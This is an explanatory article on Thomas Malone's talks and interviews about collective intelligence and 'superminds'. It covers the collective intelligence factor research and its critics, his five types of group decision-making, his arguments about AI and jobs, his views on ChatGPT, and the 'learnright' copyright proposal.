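# Thomas W. Malone's Talks and Interviews on Superminds and AI

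## Who is Thomas Malone, and what did he tell Edge in 2012?

Thomas W. Malone is a professor of management at MIT's Sloan School. He founded and directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, which studies how people and computers can act intelligently together. In its biography *Thomas W. Malone*, the center credits him with a 1987 article that predicted much of electronic commerce, including online buying and selling. His book *The Future of Work* (2004) summed up two decades of research on how businesses organise themselves, and *Superminds* (2018) is about groups that include computers. He has also worked as a research scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, co-founded four software companies and earned 11 patents.

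Since at least 2010, when he discussed the nature of intelligence at Davos with other MIT faculty, Malone has told public audiences that groups can be intelligent, as individuals can. On this view, artificial intelligence is best understood as a new member of human groups.

Malone (2012) defined collective intelligence as "groups of individuals acting collectively in ways that seem intelligent" in *Collective Intelligence*, a conversation with the science website Edge.org. Families, companies, countries and armies all count. He later used the word "supermind", which he took for the title of his 2018 book, to mean any group of people, computers or both that shows collective intelligence. In *Shaping a collaborative future*, a 2024 interview with Asian Management Insights, he called the word "just shorthand" for a "collectively intelligent system", so it adds no new claim. The definition is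 very broad, as he says himself. A group only has to seem intelligent to an observer, and most working organisations would meet that test at least some of the time. He also allowed for collective stupidity, and told Edge that he wanted to know which conditions produce each.

### The Edge conversation

Edge published the half-hour conversation on 21 November 2012. Malone organised it around his centre's guiding question: how can we connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before? He said that taking this question seriously often leads to something very different from the organisations we know.

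His examples were Google and Wikipedia. Millions of people write web pages and link them to one another, and Google's software collects that knowledge. When someone types a question, the answer often seems "amazingly intelligent, at least by some definition". He later used the same example for ChatGPT. Thousands of unpaid volunteers wrote Wikipedia with almost no central control. He thought cases like these were barely the beginning.

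Malone's group collected more than 200 examples of collective intelligence and looked for recurring design patterns, which he called "genes". They had found about 19. Linux, the free operating system, combines two contrasting genes. Anyone may contribute a module, which is the "crowd" gene, but Linus Torvalds and a few lieutenants decide which modules go into the next version, which is the "hierarchy" gene. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who blogged about the conversation, wrote that the group identified these building blocks by asking of each organisation who performs a task, why they do it, what they are doing and how.

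Malone was spending most of his time on the Climate CoLab, an online platform he had helped to build. Almost 4,000 people wrote proposals there for dealing with climate change, often with collaborators they had met on the site. Winners of its annual contests had briefed audiences at the United Nations and on Capitol Hill. This is evidence that the platform could attract people and get them a hearing, but Malone offered no comparison to show whether their plans were better than what experts would have written.

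The largest group Malone considered was all of humanity. He said that as connections multiply, it becomes more and more useful to think of people and their computers together as "a kind of global brain". The phrase was already in use before then. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review, treats it as a metaphor for an emerging, collectively intelligent network, something like a nervous system for humanity. Malone presented the idea only as a useful way to think, but he added that the future of our species may depend on using this global intelligence to make choices that are wise as well as smart. He ended his Asian Management Insights interview twelve years later with nearly the same sentence.

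Malone told Edge that as a second-year student in the early 1970s, he read an article by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and worried that the field's problems would all be solved before he could graduate. An older friend reassured him. Forty years later, many of those problems were still unsolved, and Malone proposed getting around them by building intelligent systems "without requiring all of the intelligence to be provided by the computers". He said "it's not cheating" if people solve part of the problem. In his view, the combined system was the goal all along, so an AI system that needs human help can still be a success.

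### The experiments on group intelligence

Most of what Malone told Edge is a perspective that is hard to test, but he also outlined experiments with measured results. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, a 2010 paper in *Science* by Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, including Malone, reports the numbers.

The method comes from IQ testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests measure different skills, such as using words and working with numbers. Psychologists sum up this tendency in a single score, general intelligence, and the researchers asked whether groups have one too. Here a group is intelligent if it performs well across a wide range of tasks, which is a much narrower idea than acting in "ways that seem intelligent".

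Malone spoke of about 200 groups of two to five people. The exact figure is 192, with 40 groups of three in a first study and 152 groups of two to five in a second. The researchers randomly assigned the 699 participants to groups. The groups thought up uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles from an IQ test, planned a shopping trip under constraints, made moral judgements and typed text together. Some groups also built Lego structures under complicated rules.

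Researchers calculate the factor from those scores in three steps. First, they score every group on every task. Second, they correlate each task with every other task across the groups. In the first study, the average correlation was .28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Third, they find the weights that let a single weighted total account for as much of the variation on all the tasks as possible. That total is the group's score on the collective intelligence factor, or *c*.

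In the first study, the factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next factor for 18%. The 43% is in the usual range for individual IQ tests, but it mostly restates the .28 correlation between tasks as a larger number. If five tasks all correlated at .28, one factor would account for (1 + 4 × .28)/5, or about 42%, of the variation. Even with five completely unrelated tasks, one factor would account for 20%.

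A better test is whether *c* predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated .52 with its result, while its members' average IQ correlated only .18, which could easily be chance in a sample of 40 groups. The second study ended with an architectural design task. IQ predicted performance among the 63 people who did the task alone (.33), but among groups, *c* predicted performance and average IQ did not.

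What goes with a high *c*? Woolley and colleagues reported these correlations:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Unevenness of speaking turns (some groups only) | −.41 |
| Average social perceptiveness | .26 |
| Share of women | .23 |
| IQ of the highest-scoring member | .19 |
| Average IQ of members | .15 |

Social perceptiveness is skill at reading other people's emotions. The researchers measured it by showing people photographs of eyes and asking what the person in each picture felt. They used electronic badges to count the speaking turns. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*, though one might have expected them to.

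The share of women surprised the team most. Malone stressed that this was not simply a diversity effect, since groups seemed to do better more or less steadily as the share of women rose, up to groups made up entirely of women. But women scored higher on the eyes test, and that difference largely accounted for the result. He preferred the reading that a group needs socially perceptive people, "whether those people are men or women". The original evidence for this was thin, because the test gave a one-tailed *p* of .03, and the more usual two-tailed version would have just missed the .05 threshold.

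### The dispute over the factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and judged the support for a collective intelligence factor to be weak, partly because the factor explains little of the variation on many of the tasks. Squared correlations from the 2010 paper show that *c* shares about 74% of its variation with the visual puzzles and 64% with typing, but only 18% with moral reasoning and 14% with brainstorming. Even those figures overstate the link, because each task contributes to the *c* score. Credé and Howardson also thought that two statistical artifacts might have inflated the correlations between tasks. These were the nested structure of the data and the presence of groups that weren't really trying, which would do badly at everything and so make the tasks look related. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just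 uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that leadership, communication and decision-making skill all affect a team, that no single factor can stand in for them, and that managers are always after a "silver bullet".

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks. They also denied that members' effort and abilities had inflated the correlations, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

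If able members make a group good at everything, the factor would still be real, but it would have an ordinary explanation, and Malone's conclusion that smart groups take more than smart people would be in doubt. Bates and Gupta made this argument in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they attributed around 80% of the differences in group IQ to the IQs of the members and found no significant link with social perceptiveness, turn-taking or the share of women, as Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) recount in their review of the dispute, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*.

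Attempts to find the factor in online groups have also had mixed results. The original team's *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports a first factor that explained 49% of the variation in face-to-face groups and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow described a study of text-based groups that found no dominant factor.

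The largest body of evidence supports Malone's view, and he helped assemble it. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by its members' individual skill and then its composition. The share of women still predicted performance, through social perceptiveness.

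That same year, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) examined in *g versus c* how well the factor predicts performance on separate tasks. Across 857 groups the correlation was .26, half the figure from the checkers game, with a 95% interval from .10 to .40. Three of the eight samples, which held 491 of those groups, had no control for members' own intelligence, so they can't show what *c* adds. Rowe, Hattie and Hester advised researchers to stay with individual IQ tests.

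More recent work suggests that the results depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. Blanchard and colleagues gave 105 pairs of Australian students three reasoning tests with definite right answers. A single factor fitted the results, but it correlated .65 with the members' own intelligence, compared with .15 in the 2010 paper. Social perceptiveness still helped, even when measured with a different test. Taking turns evenly didn't, and all-female pairs scored lower than all-male ones after adjusting for the other measures. This is a fair challenge, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Half of a puzzle test supplied the individual score and the other half went into the pair's score, which pushes the correlation up. Two people also have less to coordinate than five. The results for women fit Malone's preferred reading rather well, because women again had an indirect advantage through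 social perceptiveness, but being female brought no advantage of its own. *High-performing teams*, another study that used IQ-style tasks, reports no significant link between group intelligence and any of the three original correlates.

Woolley's side has since revised its account too. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies and 1,356 groups, the same totals as the 2021 data set, and found that a hierarchy of three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fits better than the plausible alternatives. A single number may still be a useful summary of a group, but it seems less likely than it did in 2012 to capture the whole structure.

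Malone's description of how members' intelligence relates to the group's has also changed. He told Edge that the two were "only moderately correlated", which was the wording of the *Science* paper, although its abstract said "not strongly". One of the study's authors repeated the phrase in Government Executive's *The Most Intelligent Groups Aren't Just a Bunch of Smart People* (2014), and Malone was still using it in GetSmarter's *What Makes Groups More Intelligent?* (2022). By the 2024 interview with Asian Management Insights, it had become "only weakly correlated".

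"Weakly" accurately describes the 2010 data. A correlation of .15 means that members' average IQ accounts for about 2% of the differences between groups, and psychologists usually reserve "moderate" for correlations nearer .3. The word fits the field as a whole less well. The correlations in the studies that Rowe and colleagues collected range from −.05 to .34, according to Blanchard and colleagues, and the link can be strong on tasks that resemble IQ tests. Malone therefore adopted "weakly", which fits his own study, after other researchers' results had begun to suggest a stronger link. In the same interview he said that the three correlates "significantly influenced" a group's intelligence, which is a causal claim, but the 2010 study measured only correlations.

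### How the press and bloggers received it

Hardly any of this argument was under way in November 2012, and the first readers were enthusiastic. Two days after the conversation appeared, George Dvorsky (2012) reported on it for the science and culture site io9 in *The emerging science of 'collective intelligence'*, with "the rise of the global brain" in the headline. He called the conversation fascinating and marvelled that Malone was developing "an entirely new scientific discipline to back his case". Malone had made the smaller claim that a field was "congealing" around many researchers, about 20 of whom had spoken at its first academic conference that April. Dvorsky also presented what Malone had offered as a useful way of thinking about the planet as something that evolution might one day produce.

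On 3 December the *New York Times* climate blog Dot Earth discussed what Malone had told Edge. Edge preserves part of the post as *Exploring Humanity's Evolving 'Global Brain'* (2012), which describes Malone's centre as studying the human capacity to think beyond one person's mind.

Wladawsky-Berger went back to the *Science* paper and explained both studies. He concluded, more cautiously than io9, that there "seems to be evidence" for a measurable group intelligence and that it needed much more research. Two readers replied. One doubted that humanity learns much from its history, however well connected it becomes, and wrote, "Collectively, we're still just babies with sharp knives." The other, who ran training sessions for an auditorium audience and thousands of remote viewers, hoped that a live chat might keep a few talkers from dominating.

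## What did he tell audiences about superminds and jobs?

*Superminds* came out in May 2018, and Malone spent the next year and a half explaining it to business and public audiences. In *How AI is changing knowledge work* (2019), an episode of MIT Technology Review's Business Lab podcast, he traced the idea to a 2005 dinner with the investor Esther Dyson and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, after he had spoken at a conference at Stanford. Vinge talked about superhuman intelligence, and by the end of the meal Malone had "finally admitted" to himself what he would work on next. Dyson and Vinge both later endorsed the book, and their endorsements appear on the centre's web page for it.

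While promoting his book, Malone spoke at Congreso Futuro in Santiago, Chile, in January 2019 about how superminds could help us become "the species we want to be". That August he discussed the book at the National Book Festival in Washington (Library of Congress, *2019 Festival Videos*, 2019).

There is little evidence of how audiences reacted. After the BBC World Service programme Business Matters interviewed him on 29 November 2018, commentators discussed the interview for nearly eight minutes, about as long as the interview itself. C-SPAN, the American public affairs network, gave him a call-in programme on the day of the book festival. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists both broadcasts but doesn't summarise them. That October he opened a lecture series on the future of work in Santa Fe, New Mexico, hosted by the School for Advanced Research (SAR). SAR held an informal discussion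 afterwards for up to 25 people and sent them readings beforehand, but its announcement can't show what anyone said. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, described a lunchtime conversation between Malone and the author Geoff Mulgan as "inspiring", which is weak evidence because Nesta organised the event.

There is better evidence that the public mood changed his talks. Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, the host of Business Lab, asked whether he was still as optimistic as when he began the book. Malone replied that he had never thought superminds were always good, citing Nazi Germany as one that was effective and evil. But he had deliberately stressed the positive possibilities, and the book came out around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook users' data. He now made a point of saying early in his talks that computers can also make superminds more stupid,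 as when fake news influences voters.

### Five ways for a group to decide

The book sorts superminds by how the group reaches decisions. Malone gave a compact account of the scheme to Asian Management Insights in 2024:

| Type | How the group decides | Malone's example | What computers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | It delegates decisions to individual members | Google | Algorithms make the operational decisions behind each search result, and people train, manage and maintain the algorithms |
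| Democracy | Members vote | "Liquid" democracies | Members vote directly on the issues they care about and hand their other votes to a person or a computer |
| Market | Buyers and sellers make many separate agreements, which add up to the group's decision | Financial markets | Programs trade alongside people |
| Community | Members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms | Wikipedia | People and bots edit the same articles |
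| Ecosystem | The most powerful members get what they want | Countries competing in trade, culture and war | The balance of power shifts, for instance through killer robots |

The first four types involve some cooperation, but an ecosystem follows what Malone calls "the law of the jungle". This fits a little awkwardly with his definition of a supermind as individuals acting together. The category is most useful for describing how superminds compete, as when corporations, governments and voters struggle for power in the same society.

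Most real situations mix several types, and much of the scheme's value comes from asking which type should handle a problem. In *Superminds*, an interview for the consulting firm Deloitte's magazine, Malone applied the scheme to fake news (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2019). He said society could leave the problem to markets, which hadn't worked very well so far, have government hierarchies regulate it, or let communities handle it through reputation, with widely respected organisations rating the credibility of online news sources. The scheme produces a list of options quickly but offers no way to choose among them.

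Technology affects which types of supermind are practical. Malone explained why on a later podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Hierarchies are common partly because they need little communication, since people report problems to their boss and get directions back. A company of 100 people with one boss at the top needs only 99 reporting lines to connect everyone. If every pair had to discuss a question, that would take 4,950 conversations. A vote takes fewer, but someone still has to inform all the voters and count the results. Computers make this much easier, so a group could vote far more often than every few years and use more people's knowledge in its decisions. Malone added that this doesn't make democracy the right method for every decision.

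He had used similar reasoning in a 1987 article on electronic commerce, in which he and his co-authors predicted that the economy would shift from hierarchies towards markets. *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts*, The Economist's introduction to a June 2018 interview with him, said that evidence for this was "now everywhere". Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz, though, that hierarchies still make most corporate decisions. The two claims are compatible because the prediction was about proportions across the whole economy.

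### One company, several superminds

A company has a hierarchy, a labour market and communities, whose norms most people would call the company's culture. Malone told Kara Miller, the host of the CSAIL podcast, that sometimes "the super minds fight with each other". For example, managers may order a change that the community doesn't want, and then find it much harder to make than they expected.

Guszcza described to Malone how Deloitte had built algorithms for insurance underwriters, who select and price risks. The computer completes the simplest cases, a person may need to clear up some details in the intermediate ones, and human judgement goes mainly to the complex ones. Suppose an insurer's managers order all their underwriters to use such a system. Even if the software works perfectly, many underwriters will quietly recheck the computer's cases if they believe that a good professional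 reads every file, and most of the savings will disappear. The managers could punish them for it, but then the best underwriters might leave for a competitor. In this example, the hierarchy makes the decision, the community resists it, and the labour market limits what the hierarchy can enforce.

Malone suggested asking whether some decisions belong elsewhere in the company. Perhaps the people who really know a situation should vote on it, or an internal market should decide how much of each product to make. His group later turned this into a step called "Groupify" in a design method, where people imagine how each type of group would solve their problem. That seems a sensible way to find alternatives. Managers could also use the scheme to work out where resistance might come from, though not to predict which side would win.

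### Putting computers in the group

Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz that when people talk about keeping "humans in the loop", they usually mean that computers will do almost everything while some people stand by in case of trouble. He preferred to start with the human groups that have achieved nearly everything so far and put "computers in the group".

He described four roles for them:

- **Tool:** a word processor does what its user tells it to do and little else.
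- **Assistant:** autocorrect takes some initiative, "often with amusingly off-the-mark results".
- **Peer:** Malone and Yiftach Nagar trained algorithms to predict the next play in American football games, then let them trade on their predictions in a market alongside people.
- **Manager:** traffic lights direct drivers, as police officers once did, and nobody minds.

His other example of a computer as manager was Foldit, a system in which people find new ways to fold protein molecules and a computer evaluates the results. Malone said people were better than computers at finding the folds, but AI now predicts protein structures far better than people do. The roles still make sense, but whether a person or a computer fills them can change within a few years.

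Malone thought AI was getting too much of the attention. Computers also provide what he calls hyperconnectivity, linking people to each other, and often to computers, at a much larger scale than before. Email, the web and social media involved little AI when he spoke to Deloitte, and he didn't expect that to change soon. He argued that people overestimate AI because intelligent machines are easier to imagine than to build, and underestimate hyperconnectivity because huge networks are easier to build than to imagine.

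### The argument about jobs

His slides for a 2019 talk, *Human-Computer Collaboration*, call for changing "or" to "and" in the jobs debate. People ask whether people or computers will do the work, and he wanted them to ask what people and computers could do together that was impossible before. He opened a May 2018 article for MIT Sloan Management Review with the same point, excerpted in *Learned a lot working on this book adaptation* (2018). An example he liked was Stitch Fix, a clothing company that combines personal stylists with data science to predict what its customers will want to wear.

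Malone expected jobs to disappear more slowly than many people feared, and new jobs to outnumber the lost ones. "We should probably relax about this," he said in Baskin's *In 'Superminds,' an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, an interview that MIT Sloan published that month. He noted that past automation had not led to long-term mass unemployment. In another 2018 interview, he said that even if MIT already had a perfect human-level AI in the lab, it would still take decades to take over all the world's jobs.

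Malone also said on Business Lab that companies seeking more profit had been "way too focused" on cutting costs rather than creating something customers value more. Savings eventually run out, he argued, while there is "in some sense no limit" to what a company can earn from something new. Bramson-Boudreau agreed, but pointed out that a company can budget for a cost much more easily than for an uncertain benefit. This is a problem for Malone's forecast, because if managers tend to use AI to cut jobs, as he himself complained, the new work depends on them changing their minds or on other companies creating it.

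The most memorable part of his case is about imagination. We can easily picture the jobs that might disappear, because we know people who do them, but we can't picture jobs that don't exist yet. He told Miller about his grandfather, who moved in the 1930s to the New Mexico farm where Malone later grew up. If someone had told him that his grandchildren's friends would be website designers, software developers and social media influencers, he would have asked what that even meant. Nor would he have believed that such jobs would replace those of the shoemakers, plumbers and farmers he knew. (Plumbers are an odd choice, since Malone had told Deloitte that machines weren't likely to match their skills any time soon.)

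Malone added that in 1800 "90 something percent" of American employment was in agriculture, compared with less than 2% today. The second figure is right, but the first is too high, as historical estimates are nearer 75%. The mistake hardly affects his point that most farm jobs disappeared without leaving most people unemployed. The pace of the change matters more. Agriculture's share was a little over 20% in 1930, and the whole decline took about two centuries, so much of the adjustment could happen as children chose different work from their parents, while people who lose an office job in mid-career have far less time to adjust.

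The argument from imagination is a good reason to distrust a gloomy forecast that counts only the jobs at risk, but it isn't evidence that enough new jobs will appear or that people rather than computers will do them.

Malone worried about the transition. He told Business Lab that some people would lose their jobs and be unable or unwilling to do the new ones. He proposed retraining, better matching of workers to jobs and, if necessary, financial support. He also suggested a kind of apprenticeship in which learners do real work alongside experts. If a diagnosis drew on five opinions, for example, some could come from medical students, who would build their own track records.

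Publishers presented this position very differently. MIT Sloan called it an "argument for calm", and MIT Sloan's *Putting Collective Intelligence to Work* (2018) offered a "message of reassurance". MIT Technology Review's summary of the Business Lab episode, which the software company Citrix sponsored, said Malone predicted that AI, robotics and automation "will destroy many jobs", including those of highly skilled knowledge workers, while creating new ones. Malone used milder words in the conversation itself, referring to "some individuals whose old jobs go away".

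The two versions are compatible. If ten million jobs disappeared and eleven million appeared, there would be a million more jobs, but up to ten million people would still have lost theirs. A reader who saw only one of the headlines could easily misunderstand his view.

### Is white-collar work different?

Miller put the main objection to him on the CSAIL podcast, after the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content from patterns in existing material. Earlier automation mostly replaced factory workers. She suggested that if AI can "eat into white collar work", perhaps this time is different.

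Malone agreed that generative AI would change the work of many white-collar workers, but said "we worry too much and, perhaps, in the wrong way". He thought many jobs would probably become more interesting, and that although some would disappear, most of the people who lost them would find more interesting ones. He called this an optimistic perspective and said it wouldn't be true for everyone. Miller didn't press him. She offered her own historical argument about the carriage makers and hat makers of 1900, and he agreed, then talked about his grandfather.

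That doesn't really answer her objection. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and offices, where there was plenty of work machines couldn't do. The worry is that AI can do much of the office work too, and perhaps much of whatever comes next. To answer that worry, Malone needs to say what people will still do better than AI.

He had tried to do so in the Deloitte interview, where he named general intelligence, interpersonal skills and physical skill in unpredictable places. An algorithm might diagnose illnesses better than most doctors, for instance, but patients would still need human contact and sympathy. He would not say that computers would never be creative or good with people, and he expected them to improve at both. Even if machines could eventually do everything better and more cheaply, which he thought was probably at least many decades away, people would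 still want to watch human actors and football players.

General intelligence has turned out to be the weakest of the three. Malone said in January 2019 that a five-year-old could hold a more sensible conversation, on a much wider range of topics, than any computer program. By 2024 he was telling Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT could hold intelligent conversations about "an amazing range of topics". In that interview he said people would instead set goals for computers and judge the results by human values, so they would often be "managers of computers". This work is plausible, but he didn't say how many people it would employ, and one manager may be able to supervise a great many computers.

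His forecast is also hard to test against a single year's employment figures, including those for 2026. Either heavy job losses or steady employment would fit it, because he warned of a difficult transition but also expected delays. Researchers could more easily check his claim that most displaced people will find more interesting work, by following white-collar workers who lose their jobs to AI and comparing their pay and duties before and after. Malone cited no study of this kind to Miller.

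## What has he said about ChatGPT and the dangers of AI?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. On 3 March 2023 Malone discussed generative AI on a panel at the MIT Generative AI Summit. He talked about it at more length with Kara Miller on the CSAIL podcast, in an episode that MIT CSAIL Alliances' *CSAIL Alliances Podcasts* dates to 4 December 2023.

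### Is ChatGPT a supermind?

Malone told Miller that people think of ChatGPT as a technology "taking stuff away from humans", but he sees it as something that people and computers made together. He said Google Search, the example he had given Edge in 2012, would be useless if people hadn't filled the internet with information for it to index. Similarly, he said, ChatGPT couldn't exist without the millions of pages written by people from which it learned its patterns. He made the same point to Asian Management Insights in 2024.

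This is right as history, but it doesn't show that the system still needs people once it is running. Google Search does need them, because it sends its users to pages that other people write and keep up to date. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, the results would soon be stale. Training ChatGPT, by contrast, turned the patterns in the text into a very large set of numbers, and the program computes its answers from those. If the original pages all disappeared, it could still answer most of the questions it can answer today. A doctor may owe a lot to an anatomy textbook's author, but we wouldn't say that the author is helping to treat the patient.

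Malone called systems like ChatGPT "a synergistic combination or the result of a synergistic combination" of what people and computers can do. ChatGPT fits the second description. Showing that it fits the first would take separate evidence that the people using it add something it couldn't supply by itself. His definition of a supermind doesn't settle this, because a group made up entirely of programs would qualify.

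### Computers in the group

Malone's practical advice hardly changed after ChatGPT. In his 2018 slides, he had already called for a move from "humans in the loop" to "computers in the group", and he repeated this advice to Asian Management Insights six years later.

Malone's team was working with Singapore's Changi Airport at the time and wanted to look at security screening. He said only that AI could do some of the screening and people the rest, so the details in the following example are not his. If software checks every bag and an officer deals with the alarms, that officer is a human in the loop. To put computers in the group instead, the airport would start with what the screening staff already do together, such as spotting a nervous passenger or warning the next lane, and then ask where software could help.

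The slogan's weak point is "the rest", the work left to people. Malone said that computers would do what they do better than people, "like arithmetic and certain kinds of pattern recognition". That list was already dated in 2024, and he praised ChatGPT's conversation in the same interview. As AI improves, the remaining work shrinks, and nothing in the slogan explains why it should stop shrinking. The slogan is still good advice for a company that would otherwise buy the software first and think about the work afterwards. Malone told Miller that inventing new kinds of organisation may matter even more than inventing new technology. He said the internet and databases existed without Amazon but would have been worth much less without the kind of online shop it pioneered.

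Malone's own contribution is Supermind Ideator, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The user types in a problem, and the program applies questions from his team's design method to it. Some are general (what are the parts of this problem, and what is it like?), while others, like "Groupify", concern the design of groups and the technology they use. Malone expects many of the ideas to be "stupid", but hopes that a few will be good or will prompt the user to think of something better. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence* reports that early testers created more than 10,000 ideas with the tool, though this number doesn't measure their quality.

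### The comparison with 1999

When Miller asked whether companies were too eager to believe that AI would change everything, Malone said they probably were. He compared the mood with 1999, when people expected the internet to transform business within a year or so. Almost everything they predicted did happen, he said, but it took another 10 or even 20 years. He expected generative AI to go the same way, with more overoptimism and then some disillusionment. Organisations take time to change, he said, people take time to learn new skills, and "not everybody wants to be a first mover". He also warned that companies which ignored the technology could be left behind.

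Some people Malone met told him that they had considered using generative AI and it wasn't working, while others said they used ChatGPT for everything.

The comparison is sensible about organisations but may mislead about the technology. Malone's reasons for delay all concern the people who adopt AI, while AI itself has improved very quickly since he spoke. A company that took five years to reorganise around the ChatGPT of 2023 would end up with a system that could do far more than the one it had planned for. The delay might also shrink somewhat, because AI can help companies reorganise and new companies can start without the old habits. Malone told Miller something similar, that young companies adopt new technology more easily than established ones.

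### A right to be learned from

At the summit in March 2023, Malone asked whether any of the millions of people whose writing ChatGPT depends on should be paid, and suggested a legal framework called "learnright". The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence summarises it as the right for AI systems to learn from information that others create, but not to copy it. Read literally, this summary gives the right to the AI system, but in later versions the right belongs to the creator, and the AI company has to buy permission. Malone presented the idea to a legal audience in Bloomberg Law on 26 June 2023, under the headline "AI Will Profit From Artists, But New 'Learnright' Laws Could Help".

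In December 2025, Frank Pasquale, Malone and Andrew Ting published their full proposal in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*. It would give copyright holders an exclusive right, called learnright, to license their work for AI training. Pasquale and Ting both teach law. Malone and Pasquale then wrote a shorter version for the website Tech Policy Press, *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'* (2026). They would add learnright to American copyright law as a seventh exclusive right, beside existing ones such as the right to copy a work or perform it in public.

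Copyright isn't enough because, although it stops people from copying a work without permission, it has always let them learn from one. Malone and Pasquale think this arrangement depended on the limits of human learning. A painter who studies another artist's style might produce a few dozen competing pictures a year, while an AI system can take in millions of works and then produce cheap substitutes for almost anyone's. A chatbot can also paraphrase a news site's story without infringing copyright, and readers then have no need to visit the site and see its advertisements. Even if the courts decide that AI companies may not copy works for training, there still won't be a legal right designed to cover learning.

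The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Creators who want protection register their work. Anything unregistered gets no learnright, and human learning stays free.
2. Brokers gather the rights of many creators and offer them to AI companies as a package, much as the American society ASCAP collects fees from radio stations for songwriters.
3. The companies and brokers agree on prices, and the brokers pass the money on.
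4. Auditors check which data each company used for training. Rewards for whistleblowers and steep penalties discourage cheating.

Brokers would greatly reduce the number of negotiations. Five AI companies dealing separately with 100,000 writers would need 500,000 agreements. With ten brokers, the companies would need 50, although each writer would still have to sign up with a broker. The auditors would look only at what went into a system, which is much easier than tracing a given answer back to particular texts.

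"Copyright law wasn't designed for a world with generative AI," Malone told MIT Sloan in May 2026. His main argument is that without something like learnright, people would have much less reason to create new work. In *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training*, Eastwood also recounts the argument that American AI companies are inconsistent, because they accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of stealing from them yet train on other people's work without paying for it.

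The Tech Policy Press article is gloomier than Malone's talks about jobs. He had told Miller that people worry too much, but he and Pasquale wrote in the article that "it's hard to imagine many current markets for creative human expression surviving". In another essay, he and Ting warn that AI trained on workers' own output may wholly or partly displace millions of them. Some of the difference may be due to his co-authors, or because he was arguing for a new law in both pieces. The two positions are also compatible if displaced writers find other good jobs. Still, Malone used to warn audiences that failing to imagine future work is a poor reason for pessimism, and the same caution applies to future markets for art.

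### The case against learnright

Some critics reject the premise. Techdirt's *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool To 'Solve' The Problems Of AI* argues that training is equivalent to learning from a book, which nobody would call copyright infringement, and that copyright has always protected middlemen more than artists. A commentator for Brookings, an American research institute, thinks AI companies have the better case under existing law because their systems rarely produce anything very similar to a particular work they copied. He holds this view even though Meta trained its Llama 3 model on a pirated copy of his own book.

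These are good reasons to think that the companies may win in court, but they are weaker objections to learnright, because Malone and his co-authors want a new right in case existing law permits training. The objection about middlemen is a bigger problem for them because their scheme depends on brokers, and publishers hold the copyright in a lot of what writers produce.

RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, which is sympathetic to the essay, offers the most useful criticism. It points out that the essay includes no statutory text, so it isn't clear how a law would define "learning" without covering activities that are legal now. The essay also doesn't settle whether a company would pay once for training or for as long as the model uses what it learned, or whether the company would have to retrain its model without a work if the licence expired.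 Startups might be unable to afford the best data. If the Supreme Court decided that training is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, it's unclear whether a learnright would override the decision.

Pricing may be the hardest part. Malone and Pasquale say that the government wouldn't have to set prices, and they offer ASCAP as a model. But one broker representing all the major news publishers could charge almost whatever it liked, and, as RightsTech notes, courts supervised ASCAP for decades because of that danger. A few very large AI companies could also force prices down. Earlier, in 2024, Pasquale and Sun proposed dealing with unlicensed use through a levy on AI providers, with the money going to the copyright owners whose work was used. Someone would have to set the levy's rate, but it wouldn't require thousands of separate bargains.

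Pasquale, Malone and Ting expect fees to be reasonable because AI can learn from many different sources. If one novelist asks too much, a company can train on another's work. But this competition might also leave most creators earning very little. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year and divided it equally among five million registered creators, each would get $200, a weak incentive to write a novel. A real market would give more to large news archives and less to most individuals. People who wrote forum posts or amateur web pages would probably never register, so many of the people whom Malone credits with making ChatGPT possible would receive nothing. Learnright is more convincing as a way to support professional publishing than to repay everyone who contributed.

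The law remains unsettled. RightsTech reports that creators and companies had filed at least 128 American lawsuits over AI and copyright by mid-2026, 116 of them still active, and another 162 abroad. Malone and Pasquale put the number of American suits at 87 in March. Most of the American cases are about training, and the defendants argue fair use. According to Eastwood, rulings involving Anthropic and Meta suggest that whether training is fair use depends on the circumstances, including the effect on the market for the original work. As of May 2026, no generative AI case had reached the Supreme Court and the US Copyright Office had made no binding decision. Congress would have to pass a law to establish learnright.

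### From partner to species

In MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight*, an undated interview, Malone also suggested thinking of today's AI as a new "species" of intelligence that now shares the Earth with us. This description seems inconsistent with the rest of his case. He said AI is better than humans at some things and worse at others, and that the challenge is to live and work constructively with it. The newsletter Mind and Iron headlined its 7 September 2023 interview with him "AI means sharing our planet with a new form of intelligence", though an editor may have chosen those words.

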